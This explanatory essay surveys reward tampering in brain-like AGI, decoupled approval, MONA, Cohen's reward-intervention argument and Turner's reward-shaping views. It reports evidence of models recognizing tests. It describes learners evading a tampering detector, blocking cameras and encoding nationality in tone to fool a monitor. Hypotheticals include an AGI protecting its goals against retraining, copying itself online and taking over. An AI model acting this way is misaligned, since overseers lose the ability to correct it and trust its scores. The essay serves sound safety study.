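A clock is the simplest clue that the AGI has been paused. If it presses "send" at 10:02 and the next time it sees is 10:09, it can tell that something happened in between. The operators could set its clock back and hold its incoming mail, but this gets harder the more the AGI deals with the outside world. If rewards come only after pauses, the jump in time may become a cue like the rats' lever. Adding pauses with no score would make the jump a worse predictor of reward.

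The AGI could also find records of its own training in a log file, or read about how people train AI systems, possibly including Byrnes's description of the scheme. A general-purpose assistant needs to know a lot about computers and companies, and it would be hard to give it that knowledge while keeping it ignorant of reinforcement learning.

If the AGI learns about the scorer, it won't immediately want the scorer's approval, but it may wonder what score it will get as it presses "send". The reward then arrives while that thought is active, so the thought gets some of the credit. Blocking should limit that credit if the AGI learns about the scorer late, so keeping the scorer secret for most of training still has some value.

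Even an AGI that never suspects it is being scored can notice that some emails are satisfying to send. It can form a concept of that feeling and come to want it. Omitting the reward signal from the world-model's inputs helps, but the AGI could still observe that it is keener on some kinds of work than it was last week and infer that something is changing its preferences. If it can read its own memory while it runs, it can look for the number responsible, and the protection then depends on computer security.

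### Current models often recognize tests

Today's language models already make inferences of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, and told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best.

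Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They did not measure whether models wonder about this unprompted. The style of the transcripts also affected the answers. Differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed, and the researchers had to correct for this. Models also seem to register the difference between tests and real use without being asked to report it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models, and in all six a simple classifier could use that activity to separate test prompts from real ones.

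Evidence from training bears more directly on the problem of hiding the source of reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. o3 also reasoned more about graders, rewards and oversight in general, including on ordinary engineering problems, and more often searched its surroundings for a grader. Longer reasoning didn't explain the change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a similar rise across o3's training, though o3 rarely recognized a test and then explicitly chose against what the grader would reward.

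Some of the words o3 used for its overseers, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", were so unexpected that the OpenAI researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. A team that relied on hiding the source of reward might have similar trouble telling when the learner had discovered it.

So far the consequences seem limited. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behavior. In a sample of recent traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewers confirmed that the agent reasoned about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations.

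Nobody gave o3 a view of its grader, but it began to reason about one anyway, so it would be rash to expect a more capable learner to stay ignorant of where its reward comes from for long. A brain-like AGI might find this harder to work out than o3 did, because language models learn from vast amounts of human text, much of it about AI, and a brain-like AGI might start with less. Finding the wire that carries the reward is also harder than guessing that a test is under way.

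### The argument that no observation can settle it

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that secrecy alone does not solve the problem, because an agent that learns its goal from rewards can never rule out that the goal is for the reward itself to be sent. Cohen explains the reasoning in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

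In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has seen so far. Either the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. The reward is now 1, whatever the box displays, so the first hypothesis is wrong. No experiment can refute the second in the same way, because nothing affects the reward without passing through the camera. An agent that wants as much reward as possible will then try to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

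The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so sees the value of an experiment.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Experiments cost it little compared with what it could gain.
5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
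6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Hiding the source mainly targets the assumptions about bias and cost. In Cohen's example of an agent that plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory with a planet, a computer and a program that checks for checkmate. The agent wouldn't bother with the more complicated theory, and would struggle to test it by moving pawns. The pause-and-score scheme is meant to put an AGI in the same position, where "I get reward for good emails" is the only idea worth considering. But Cohen points out that an agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras already has the pieces of the more complicated theory. An AGI that knows enough to be useful could therefore easily think of the true source of its reward.

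One of Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt the slightly longer hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees except when the operators signal otherwise. He would like researchers to study whether enough exceptions could make that hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously.

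A more basic objection is that an agent can know where reward comes from without wanting reward. Alex Turner holds this view, and it follows from Byrnes's picture of an agent whose desires a little demon edits. One critic gave the example of a monk who realizes that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen answered the objection with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. The agent can do well only if it uses the first rounds to work out what earns points. So it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and it can tamper with whatever it observes. Cohen also doubts that a machine could get far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to get reward.

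The video games don't show which side is right, because a player who wants to win fairly also learns from the score and doesn't want a fake one. The two sides disagree about whether an advanced agent learns its ultimate aims by treating reward as evidence, or already has aims and uses reward only to learn how to achieve them. Cohen's idealized agent does the first. A brain-like AGI doesn't quite do either, because rewards change its aims directly, without it having to infer anything from them. It could therefore conclude that the second hypothesis about the camera is true and still care about the world.

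That weakens the argument as applied to a brain-like AGI but doesn't make the AGI safe. If it covered the camera out of curiosity or by accident and a large reward followed, credit assignment would make covering the camera attractive to it, even if it never reasoned about what reward is for. Hiding the source of reward makes such accidents less likely.

Cohen's interviewers also raised the case of humans, who evolved under selection for leaving descendants but mostly don't try to have as many as possible. He replied that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to new ways of having children, such as sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on imagined situations and correct such gaps much sooner. This reply works best for algorithms that keep selecting for reward until little else remains. It applies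 less clearly to the first section's AGI, which never finishes converging.

Some designs avoid Cohen's conclusion without hiding the source of reward, by breaking one of his assumptions. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little to gain from giving up reward to run an experiment. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by its worst outcome under any theory the agent finds plausible, which discourages it from trying anything radically new.

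### Guarding the source instead

Bostrom's cryptographic reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers, guard a reward source that the AI knows about. The AI would value only strings that its designers generated before creating it, so it would gain nothing by writing a high number into its own memory. Byrnes suggests that releasing a string could require approval from several keyholders, though he still has a low opinion of the plan. The guards have to succeed every time because the AI still wants the reward, a desire that hiding the source would, if it worked, prevent from forming.

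### A hidden scorer can still be fooled

Byrnes doesn't recommend hiding the source either. He expects that an AGI trained with the pause-and-score scheme would want to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could aggressively gain power. His reason, which has little to do with wireheading, is that the scorer can reward only what they notice, and the AGI's values will adapt to that.

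Suppose the AGI writes in an email that it has checked some figures when it hasn't. The scorer can't tell, and gives the email full marks. Another email admits that the figures are doubtful, and gets a lower score. Scoring mistakes like these would shift value from good work to the reward button if the AGI could see it. When the button is hidden, they shift value to "an email that looks good to its reader" instead, because that now predicts the score best. In the same way, the AGI learns that getting caught is bad rather than that misbehaving is bad.

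One of Byrnes's readers defended hiding the reward button, citing Turner's argument that an AGI would form stable values around its tasks while the button was hidden and would later protect those values from it. Byrnes doubts that those values would be the right ones. The reader acknowledged this risk and compared it to punishing students for cheating, which teaches some that cheating is wrong and others to wait until the teacher leaves the room.

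An AGI of the second sort has no objection to a takeover that nobody can detect or stop, and money and power would help it get almost anything it wanted. Byrnes makes no strong claim about what it would want. His prediction rests on an argument and has no experiment on a brain-like learner to support it. It should be weaker where the scorer makes few mistakes, but it applies even if the AGI never learns that a scorer exists. The scorer also reads the same email that the AGI sends, so an email can score higher by misleading its reader. Decoupled approval tries to break this connection.

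## Scoring proposed actions separately from the actions taken

When a person scores an action that a learner has already taken, the action may have changed the score by misleading the person, pressing the reward button, or overwriting the file that holds the ratings. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed letting the learner carry out one action and training it on the score of another. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such training does not favor tampering. The proof covers simple learning algorithms, and the experiments so far have used small simulated worlds and language models. Predicting the method's effect on a brain-like AGI requires a separate argument.

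### How decoupled approval works

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Ordinary training reinforces whatever raises the ratings, including changing the user. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) suggest that such an assistant might get its user hooked on games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy.

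In decoupled approval, the overseer (whoever gives the feedback) provides approval instead of reward. Approval is a judgment of how good an action is in the long run. An assistant that spends an hour reading a contract has achieved nothing yet, but the overseer can approve if she expects the reading to be useful later. Her scores only need to rank the possible actions correctly.

Since approval already takes the future into account, the learner can ignore all later scores and pick the action with the highest approval now. This means setting γ to zero in the equation for the reward prediction error. If γ were above zero, the learner could gain by tampering now to collect inflated scores later.

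An action could still inflate its own score, so at each step the learner draws two actions independently from its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses actions. It carries out one and only submits the other, called the query, to the overseer for scoring. The two are sometimes the same by chance. Training then uses the score to change how likely the learner is to choose the queried action.

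Decoupling lets the overseer give scores after the learner has acted. If the overseer instead scored every action before the learner took it, no action could affect its own score, but the learner would have to wait for a person at every step.

In the simplest version of the method, each step changes the learner by

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here s is the current situation, k is the query, and π(k | s) is the probability the policy gives to k. θ is the learner's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate, and d is the recorded score, which may be wrong. The last factor is the direction to change θ to make k more likely, so a high score makes the learner choose k more often. If k were always the action taken, this would be ordinary policy gradient training, a standard reinforcement learning method.

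### Why the tampering cancels

Suppose that tampering adds an amount c to whatever score the overseer gives. The amount may depend on what the learner did, but not on what it asked about. A button that adds points to the next score, whatever the score is for, works like this. If δ is the overseer's true approval of the query, the recorded score is δ + c, and the average update is proportional to

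E[(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

where E means the average. The last term splits into a product because the learner draws the action, which determines c, independently of the query. And the second factor of that product is zero. It equals the sum over all queries of π × ∇ log π, which is the sum of ∇π, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes must add up to nothing. What remains is the average update that the learner would have received from honest scores.

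A learner might have two actions, "work" and "tamper", and at first choose them equally often. Work earns an approval of 1. Tampering earns 0 but adds 10 to the next score. Ordinary training credits work with 1 and tampering with 10, so the learner soon tampers all the time.

With decoupling and even odds, there are four equally likely cases. In each case, a score pushes the simplest such learner toward the action it asked about by half the size of the score.

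| Action taken | Query | Recorded score | Push toward work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5 |

Queries about work score 6 on average and queries about tampering score 5, so training favors work. The average push is 0.25, the same as if nobody could tamper. On average, work stays ahead by 1 point however often the learner tampers. But the case in the last row makes tampering more likely, and the other cases take many steps to make up for it.

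Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled policy-gradient learner preferred work on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs, while the same learner without decoupling did so in none.

Another version learns a value for each action and mostly picks the action with the highest value. It needed a correction because, whenever the learner values tampering more, it mostly tampers and mostly queries tampering, so the inflated scores go to the tampering queries. The correction makes the updates larger for actions that the learner rarely queries. With it, 98% of runs passed the same test, compared with 15% without it.

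### When the cancellation fails

If the button instead raises only the scores of queries about tampering, training favors tampering. Queries about work always score 1, while queries about tampering score 10 whenever the learner has just tampered, which is half the time, so they average 5. An assistant might do the same by persuading its user that persuading users is good. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and they accept that their assumption is too strong for many real situations.

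Decoupling still helps if tampering is rare to begin with. If the learner tampers on 5% of steps, queries about tampering return an average score of 0.5, which is less than the 1 for work, so the learner tampers even less. Above 10%, tampering scores higher than work and the learner tampers more. Without decoupling, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1, however rare tampering is. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee along these lines is provable, but left the proof for later.

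A button that sets every score to 10 does less harm. Queries about work then average 5.5 and queries about tampering average 5. The gap closes completely only if the learner tampers all the time, because every query then scores 10 and the scores carry no information.

Decoupling protects the overseer's judgment from what the AGI has done, but the query itself can still mislead her. If she believes a false claim in a proposed email, the claim raises the score even if the AGI never sends the email.

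### Apples and movable scores

To test the method, Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world without a protected reward channel. The world stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the learner can push or throw. Moving one block falsifies the score for a single step, while moving the other also falsifies every later score.

In the main task, the learner walked around a room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. It could also stand on a sensor to unlock a door with a large apple behind it, worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues used a neural network trained on the true rewards as the overseer. The overseer gave no penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and true scores ever differed by more than 10.

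| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True points per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, learned values | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, learned values | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
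| Baseline with scores that nobody can tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline learner had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental, and the best decoupled learner did no worse. Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval and ignoring later scores, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A learner with approval alone collected apples until its path took it near the blocks, threw one to get a high score, and went back to the apples. It did not go looking for chances to tamper.

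These figures average only two training runs for each method. For most methods, tampering differed by less than 3 percentage points between the two runs, but with standard training it varied by 20 points over three runs. Decoupling's success here is encouraging because, according to Uesato and colleagues, REALab doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption in their proof.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labeled examples. It reduced the learner's reward in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode once that probability passed one half. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard learner it had not been trained on. But a new learner trained against the detector learned to evade it by spinning around between the two blocks and moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The detector worked well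 only for the baseline learner, which had no reason to evade it, and cut that learner's tampering from 6% to 2%.

Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, reviewed this work in his Alignment Newsletter and liked how little it requires of the overseer. If an assistant proposes rewriting its own ratings file, the overseer only needs to see that this wouldn't help her, not that it would corrupt the training.

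Shah also noted that REALab puts the blocks back after every episode. In reality, a learner that rewrites its reward code might never receive an honest score again. Decoupled training does not reinforce the rewriting, but the learner has to try it before that makes any difference, and one attempt may be enough to do the damage. He thought the method might work better for a system that reasons in advance, since it might never try. (Planning by the present reward function, which a later section covers, also aims to remove the incentive before the act.)

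Another problem is that most of the learners took about 100 million steps, far more than any person could score. Other approval-based methods, though, have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. The overseer also has to judge actions whose effects she never sees.

### MONA

The closest successor to this early work came from the same company five years later. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) kept the approval and the focus on the present step but dropped the separate query. A MONA learner gets a score for the action it takes, but the overseer must base that score on how good the action looks and never on how it turned out.

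The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner gets a high total reward by combining several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a learner might block a camera and then cheat out of its view. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA learner has nothing to gain from controlling any later situation or score. But it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking now.

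MONA was tested in three settings. In the main experiments, MONA and ordinary training used the same scores, but only ordinary training credited earlier steps with the scores from later ones.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model got lower measured scores but wrote better code.

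In another experiment, the model handled loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalized any hint of nationality. The researchers designed the task so that the decision scored as correct always depended on nationality, and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances more favorably than those of an English teacher with identical figures. The model trained with MONA got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality on the form.

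The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model with ordinary training still hid the information. The researchers think this model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training began, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide anything.

The last setting, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to tampering with a reward channel. A simple learner on a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when a box goes in, but the learner can block the camera with one box and then score twice. A learner that optimized only one step ahead, guided by approval, delivered a single box as intended. Learners that optimized further ahead learned to block the camera.

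These results depend on not basing approval on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application, then scored the rewrite by whether the decision was right. The learner began to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites again, because the fixed copy responded to tone. An overseer therefore can't evaluate a plan just by trying it and rewarding the result.

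MONA also does not prevent a trick that fits into one step. In some runs, the code-writing model wrote a long list of conditions that returned the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are usually easier to spot, and advise designers to keep each step small enough to judge.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with imperfect approval. In the original results, which Heath checked using the released data, the learner blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training. With perfect approval, MONA never blocked it and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two small classifiers trained to predict good behavior and cheating. In the best run, the learner never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million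 in the original, and most settings were run only once. A learner that has barely learned anything has little opportunity to cheat, so this doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

### What approval costs in ability

Byrnes considered this idea before it was called MONA. His essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes a version he heard from Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to Paul Christiano. The AI thinks in a closed environment, without internet access or people to talk to, and then proposes a step. Sometimes the operators freeze the AI and score the proposal without carrying it out. They use the score to update only the thinking the AI has done since its previous proposal. Shah later confirmed that MONA is the same idea.

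Byrnes agrees that this approach solves one real problem. Without it, an AI might grab a little power unnoticed, do its task better as a result, and learn from the reward to grab more. But the objection he feels most strongly about is that the approach would make an AGI much less capable, perhaps unable to do anything important.

He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out. This employee cares only about what the boss will think of the email at the gates of heaven, not whether the project succeeds. The project can move forward only as far as the boss can tell good steps from bad ones.

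Suppose the AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That may be an excellent question, but the overseer can't know this unless she understands the whole design. She also has to be able to pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals, since otherwise training won't steer the AI toward the useful one. In the extreme case, she would have to redo the project herself.

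The overseer also has trouble judging steps that gather information. The AI might propose buying a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule. She can't see whether it is unsure, so training favors purchases that sound helpful over those that fill gaps in its knowledge. She would also reject a brilliant step she couldn't understand, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players at first took for a blunder.

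Farquhar and colleagues accept the last point. They say that MONA would probably not have found Move 37, and they don't recommend it for current systems, where they think people can still notice and correct most reward hacking. But they argue that MONA can produce superhuman ability, because judging a plan is easier than coming up with one. The AI can explain its proposals, and the overseer can commission research before deciding. In the two language-model settings, true performance improved under MONA.

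Shah answered a reader's related worry that a computer-using agent would learn to please its judges and get nothing done. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, he said, she can next approve going back and clicking on the booking page. The agent would be a bit slow but still useful. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This is a good reply for booking a table, where a mistake shows up at once, but it is less convincing for the airplane, where it may take years to find out that a question was worth asking.

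Evidence from other settings is mixed. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that feedback on each step of a solution worked better than feedback on the final answer. However, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step. A mathematician can also check one step of a proof without having written the rest, which the airplane's overseer can't do. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the research organization Ought, makes a better case for judging steps in tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where nobody can wait for outcomes to train on.

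### Which thought gets the credit

A policy-gradient program specifies which action to reinforce, but credit assignment in a brain-like AGI credits whatever thought is active when the score arrives. Suppose the AGI proposes some honest work and then tampers with its scores while it waits. The inflated score for the proposal arrives while the AGI is thinking about tampering, so tampering gets some of the credit, which would undo the decoupling of scores from the actions taken.

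The designers would therefore have to stop the AGI and bring the proposal back to its mind before they delivered the score. Scoring each plan before the AGI carries it out is simpler, much as the pause-and-score scheme does with emails. An AGI that proposes a thinner coating for a solar cell would get its reward while it was thinking about the coating. If the cell later failed, the AGI would change its beliefs about coatings but receive no reward or punishment for the failure.

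Scoring proposed actions separately keeps the AGI from ever getting the large reward that could make tampering attractive, as long as the overseer turns down every plan to tamper and the AGI doesn't tamper without asking. This matters more for a brain-like AGI than for the learners in REALab. Averaging over a great many updates protected those learners, but Byrnes thinks one or two rewards can be enough to create a lasting desire.

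But the AGI would be thinking about its overseer as well as the coating when the score arrives. Byrnes points out that this kind of training rewards an AI for working out how its overseer will judge a proposal, because that leads to better scores. The thought "the overseer will like this" would then be active just before nearly every reward, in every kind of work. The overseer's mistakes would shift still more value to that thought, just as they shift value to a visible button. So the AGI could easily come to value approval for its own sake, and approval is part of the reward channel.

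The proofs don't establish what an AGI will want after such training. Uesato and colleagues showed that the average update doesn't favor tampering if the corruption is additive and independent of the query. Farquhar and colleagues showed that a learner that maximizes the MONA objective gains nothing from controlling later scores. But while the overseer is free to judge, an AGI that cares about solar cells and one that cares about her approval may propose the same plans and get the same scores. The one that wants approval would have a reason to deceive or control her if it ever had the means.

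Setting γ to zero doesn't prevent this, because it limits what training reinforces, not how far ahead the planner looks. Byrnes expects that an AGI trained this way would probably still care about the distant future. To predict the overseer's scores, it has to predict the consequences she foresees, so it will tend to associate good consequences with good scores and come to value them somewhat. Training would correct this only if caring about the future lowered the AGI's scores, and usually it would help. A capable AGI might first act against its overseer in a situation unlike any in its training, when it would be too late to correct it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a companion post also called *MONA*, take this worry seriously and offer no guarantees. They add that an agent might choose a single step that commits its future selves to its own goals, even though training doesn't reward it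 for this.

Byrnes concludes that scoring steps in advance doesn't make either of his two preferred approaches to alignment easier, though he worries that his objections may have good answers. His "Finders Keepers" rule also applies, so it matters a good deal whether the AGI understood good work before it understood its overseer.

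## Giving reward before the learner understands its own training

Designers could try to reward an AGI for good work while it still has no concept of reward, buttons or overseers, so that credit is assigned to its concepts of the work. Once the value function predicts the rewards almost perfectly, they would let the AGI learn how people train AI systems. The reward channel would then gain little credit because of blocking, in which a new cue gains little value if the reward is already predicted. This schedule requires the AGI to be ignorant only at the beginning, whereas hiding the source of reward has to work throughout training.

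### Turner's argument

Alex Turner thinks something like this order tends to come about without planning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce an agent that cares mainly about its reward. A reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and those thoughts need not be about reward.

Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward in the brain, and credit goes to thoughts such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". Someone who had instead been thinking about the pizza activating their reward circuitry would become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but it starts with a person who already thinks about reward.

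Turner then imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Eventually the AI works out what the button does, and Turner asks why it would want to press the button itself. Thoughts about trash have driven its decisions so far, and it can predict that pressing the button would only train it to press the button more. It would then collect less trash, so an AI that cares about trash would not press the button.

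One objection is that the AI might think "putting this away will lead to reward" from the start, and that training would then reinforce this thought. Turner replies that if the room is blue, the AI might also think "putting this away will lead to a view of a blue wall", and nobody worries about that. But the reward channel, unlike the walls, stays the same across tasks, and Turner notes that training on a mix of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward.

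Another objection is that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the AI gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward.

He expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary and weaker value. He also warns that an AI that accidentally hits the button while exploring would learn to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict how pressing it would change its own desires, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. So the designers have to keep guarding the button after the AI notices it, because a single accidental press is a risk until the AI understands the button's effects.

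Turner was writing mainly about learners that don't plan with a world-model, though he thinks the main lessons carry over. A critic pointed out that even a simple training method can produce a learner that pursues reward. Suppose a neural network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A network with no inputs learns to choose left, and keeps doing so if the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever. A network that remembers its past rewards can learn to try the left lever a few times, notice that it no longer gives reward, and switch without further training. This is a reason to leave the reward signal out of an AGI's inputs during the early stage, since a concept of reward is useful to a learner that can see its rewards.

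### A training story about diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines a full training run that uses this approach. The aim is a robot that wants diamonds, a much simpler goal than human values. Turner counts the training as a success if the robot ends up with the desire its makers intended, even if it then kills everyone. He stresses that he made up many of the details.

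The robot first learns to predict a large, varied dataset, then to imitate people in simulations. Some of these people walk toward diamonds because they want them. Nobody has rewarded the robot yet, but by the end of this stage it should have roughly the human concept of a diamond.

The trainers then reward the robot for approaching diamonds. "If I see a diamond, I move toward it" is a small addition to what the robot already knows, so it should learn this easily. It might instead learn to approach gems or shiny things, so the trainers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching.

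The robot's ignorance of its training is useful in the early stage because the trainers can trust that its behavior shows what it is inclined to do. A robot that likes shiny things will walk up to them, and the penalty will correct it. If it understood its training, it could avoid them on purpose to keep its liking for them.

The robot then moves on to harder tasks, solving mazes and winning chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. Its concept of a diamond plays a part in every reward, so its desire for diamonds becomes the strongest. It also comes to want power, which is useful in many tasks, and, to a lesser extent, human approval.

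Meanwhile, the robot keeps learning to predict what will happen next. That depends partly on its own actions, so it has to learn what sets off its desires. Turner compares this to a man who wants pretzels only when he is near some. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past a bag without eating any. Eventually the robot also comes to understand its training. It then has a concept of reward and develops some desire for it. Turner expects this desire to be weak because the desire for diamonds came first and the concept of a diamond is more active when the rewards arrive.

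Once the robot understands its training, it realizes that more training could weaken its desire for diamonds, so it takes precautions. For example, it might set its own learning rate to zero before an update it doesn't want. It then takes over the world and makes diamonds.

Even if everything goes to plan, the robot still has a weak desire for reward. Once it understands its training, it also protects the desires it already has, including any mistaken ones.

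This approach assumes that early training has lasting effects. One reader doubted this for very large neural networks, because each update changes them so little that the order of training may hardly matter. The reader added that larger networks usually get more training data, which might cancel out the effect. The objection applies less to a value function that learns from prediction errors, because its updates stop once the early concepts fully predict the reward, however large the network is. Another critic argued that this kind of training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds, not an AGI.

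### What people's values suggest

Children care about food and friends years before they hear of dopamine. When they learn about it, they don't usually stop caring about their friends and start planning how to stimulate their own brains. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading because it conflicts with values they already have.

A child can notice that some things feel good without knowing any neuroscience. That concept forms early enough to get some of the credit for rewards, along with food and friends. Turner thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. So people seem to end up with something like the weak wireheading drive, even though they get their first rewards before they know anything about how the brain works.

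Good early values may also fail to protect a learner from a very strong reward, since adults can become addicted to drugs after decades of caring about other things. Blocking gives little protection against a reward much larger than the learner expected, as Kamin found with rats when he strengthened the shock. So an AGI with good early values would need to avoid any reward far larger than those it got in training.

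### Rewarding too early

Credit can go only to concepts that the AGI already has. Suppose the designers start rewarding the solar-cell AGI when it knows almost nothing. It can't tell a good cell from a bad one, but it can see the needle on a meter swing to the right before each reward, so the needle gets the credit. By the time the AGI understands solar cells, the needle already predicts the reward, and blocking works against the designers by keeping credit from the concept of a good cell. The AGI wants the needle to swing to the right, and it could make that happen by tampering with the meter.

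The designers could correct this by setting up cases where the needle swings to the right for a bad cell and no reward follows. The needle would lose value, and "a good cell" could gain value because it would predict the reward better. Turner's sapphire and chairs serve the same purpose. The correction works only if the AGI already has the better concept and the designers think of the right cases.

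Byrnes's recipe in *Reward button alignment* has the AGI learn about the world before the rewards begin. A mature world-model makes it easier to get the AGI to value a chosen concept, whether the reward button or good work.

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) sets a similar condition. Programmers would find an abstract concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI and directly give that concept a high value. They would do this after the AGI understands the concept but before it is willing and able to resist, for example by making backup copies of itself or disguising its thoughts. Byrnes hopes the gap between the two will be long. He admits that this could fail, but he doesn't think the problem is unsolvable, and *My AGI safety research* (2025) still gives the plan as an example of one of his two general ideas for aligning an AGI.

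Programmers probably have less time to use early reward than to carry out Byrnes's plan. An AGI in a secure box may already think about who is scoring it while it is still unable to resist its programmers. They could still edit its values at that point, but each new reward might strengthen its interest in the scorer.

### When the window opens and closes

Early reward has to begin after the AGI can tell good work from near misses and end before it starts thinking about its rewards. This period may be long for an aim involving diamonds, which an AGI can understand without knowing anything about people. It may be very short, or not exist at all, for the aims that matter most, such as being helpful. To understand "being helpful", the AGI has to know that people want things and are pleased when they get them, which already gives it much of the concept of approval.

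Designers could check that the window has opened by giving the AGI tests like Turner's, with objects that resemble the right one. Turner also suggests looking inside the network for the features that a diamond activates, and designing scenes that the robot can get right only by using those features. Some of this work could start on small systems. Turner cites research in which neural networks of different designs learned examples in much the same order, which gives some hope that small learners could show when a larger one will acquire a concept.

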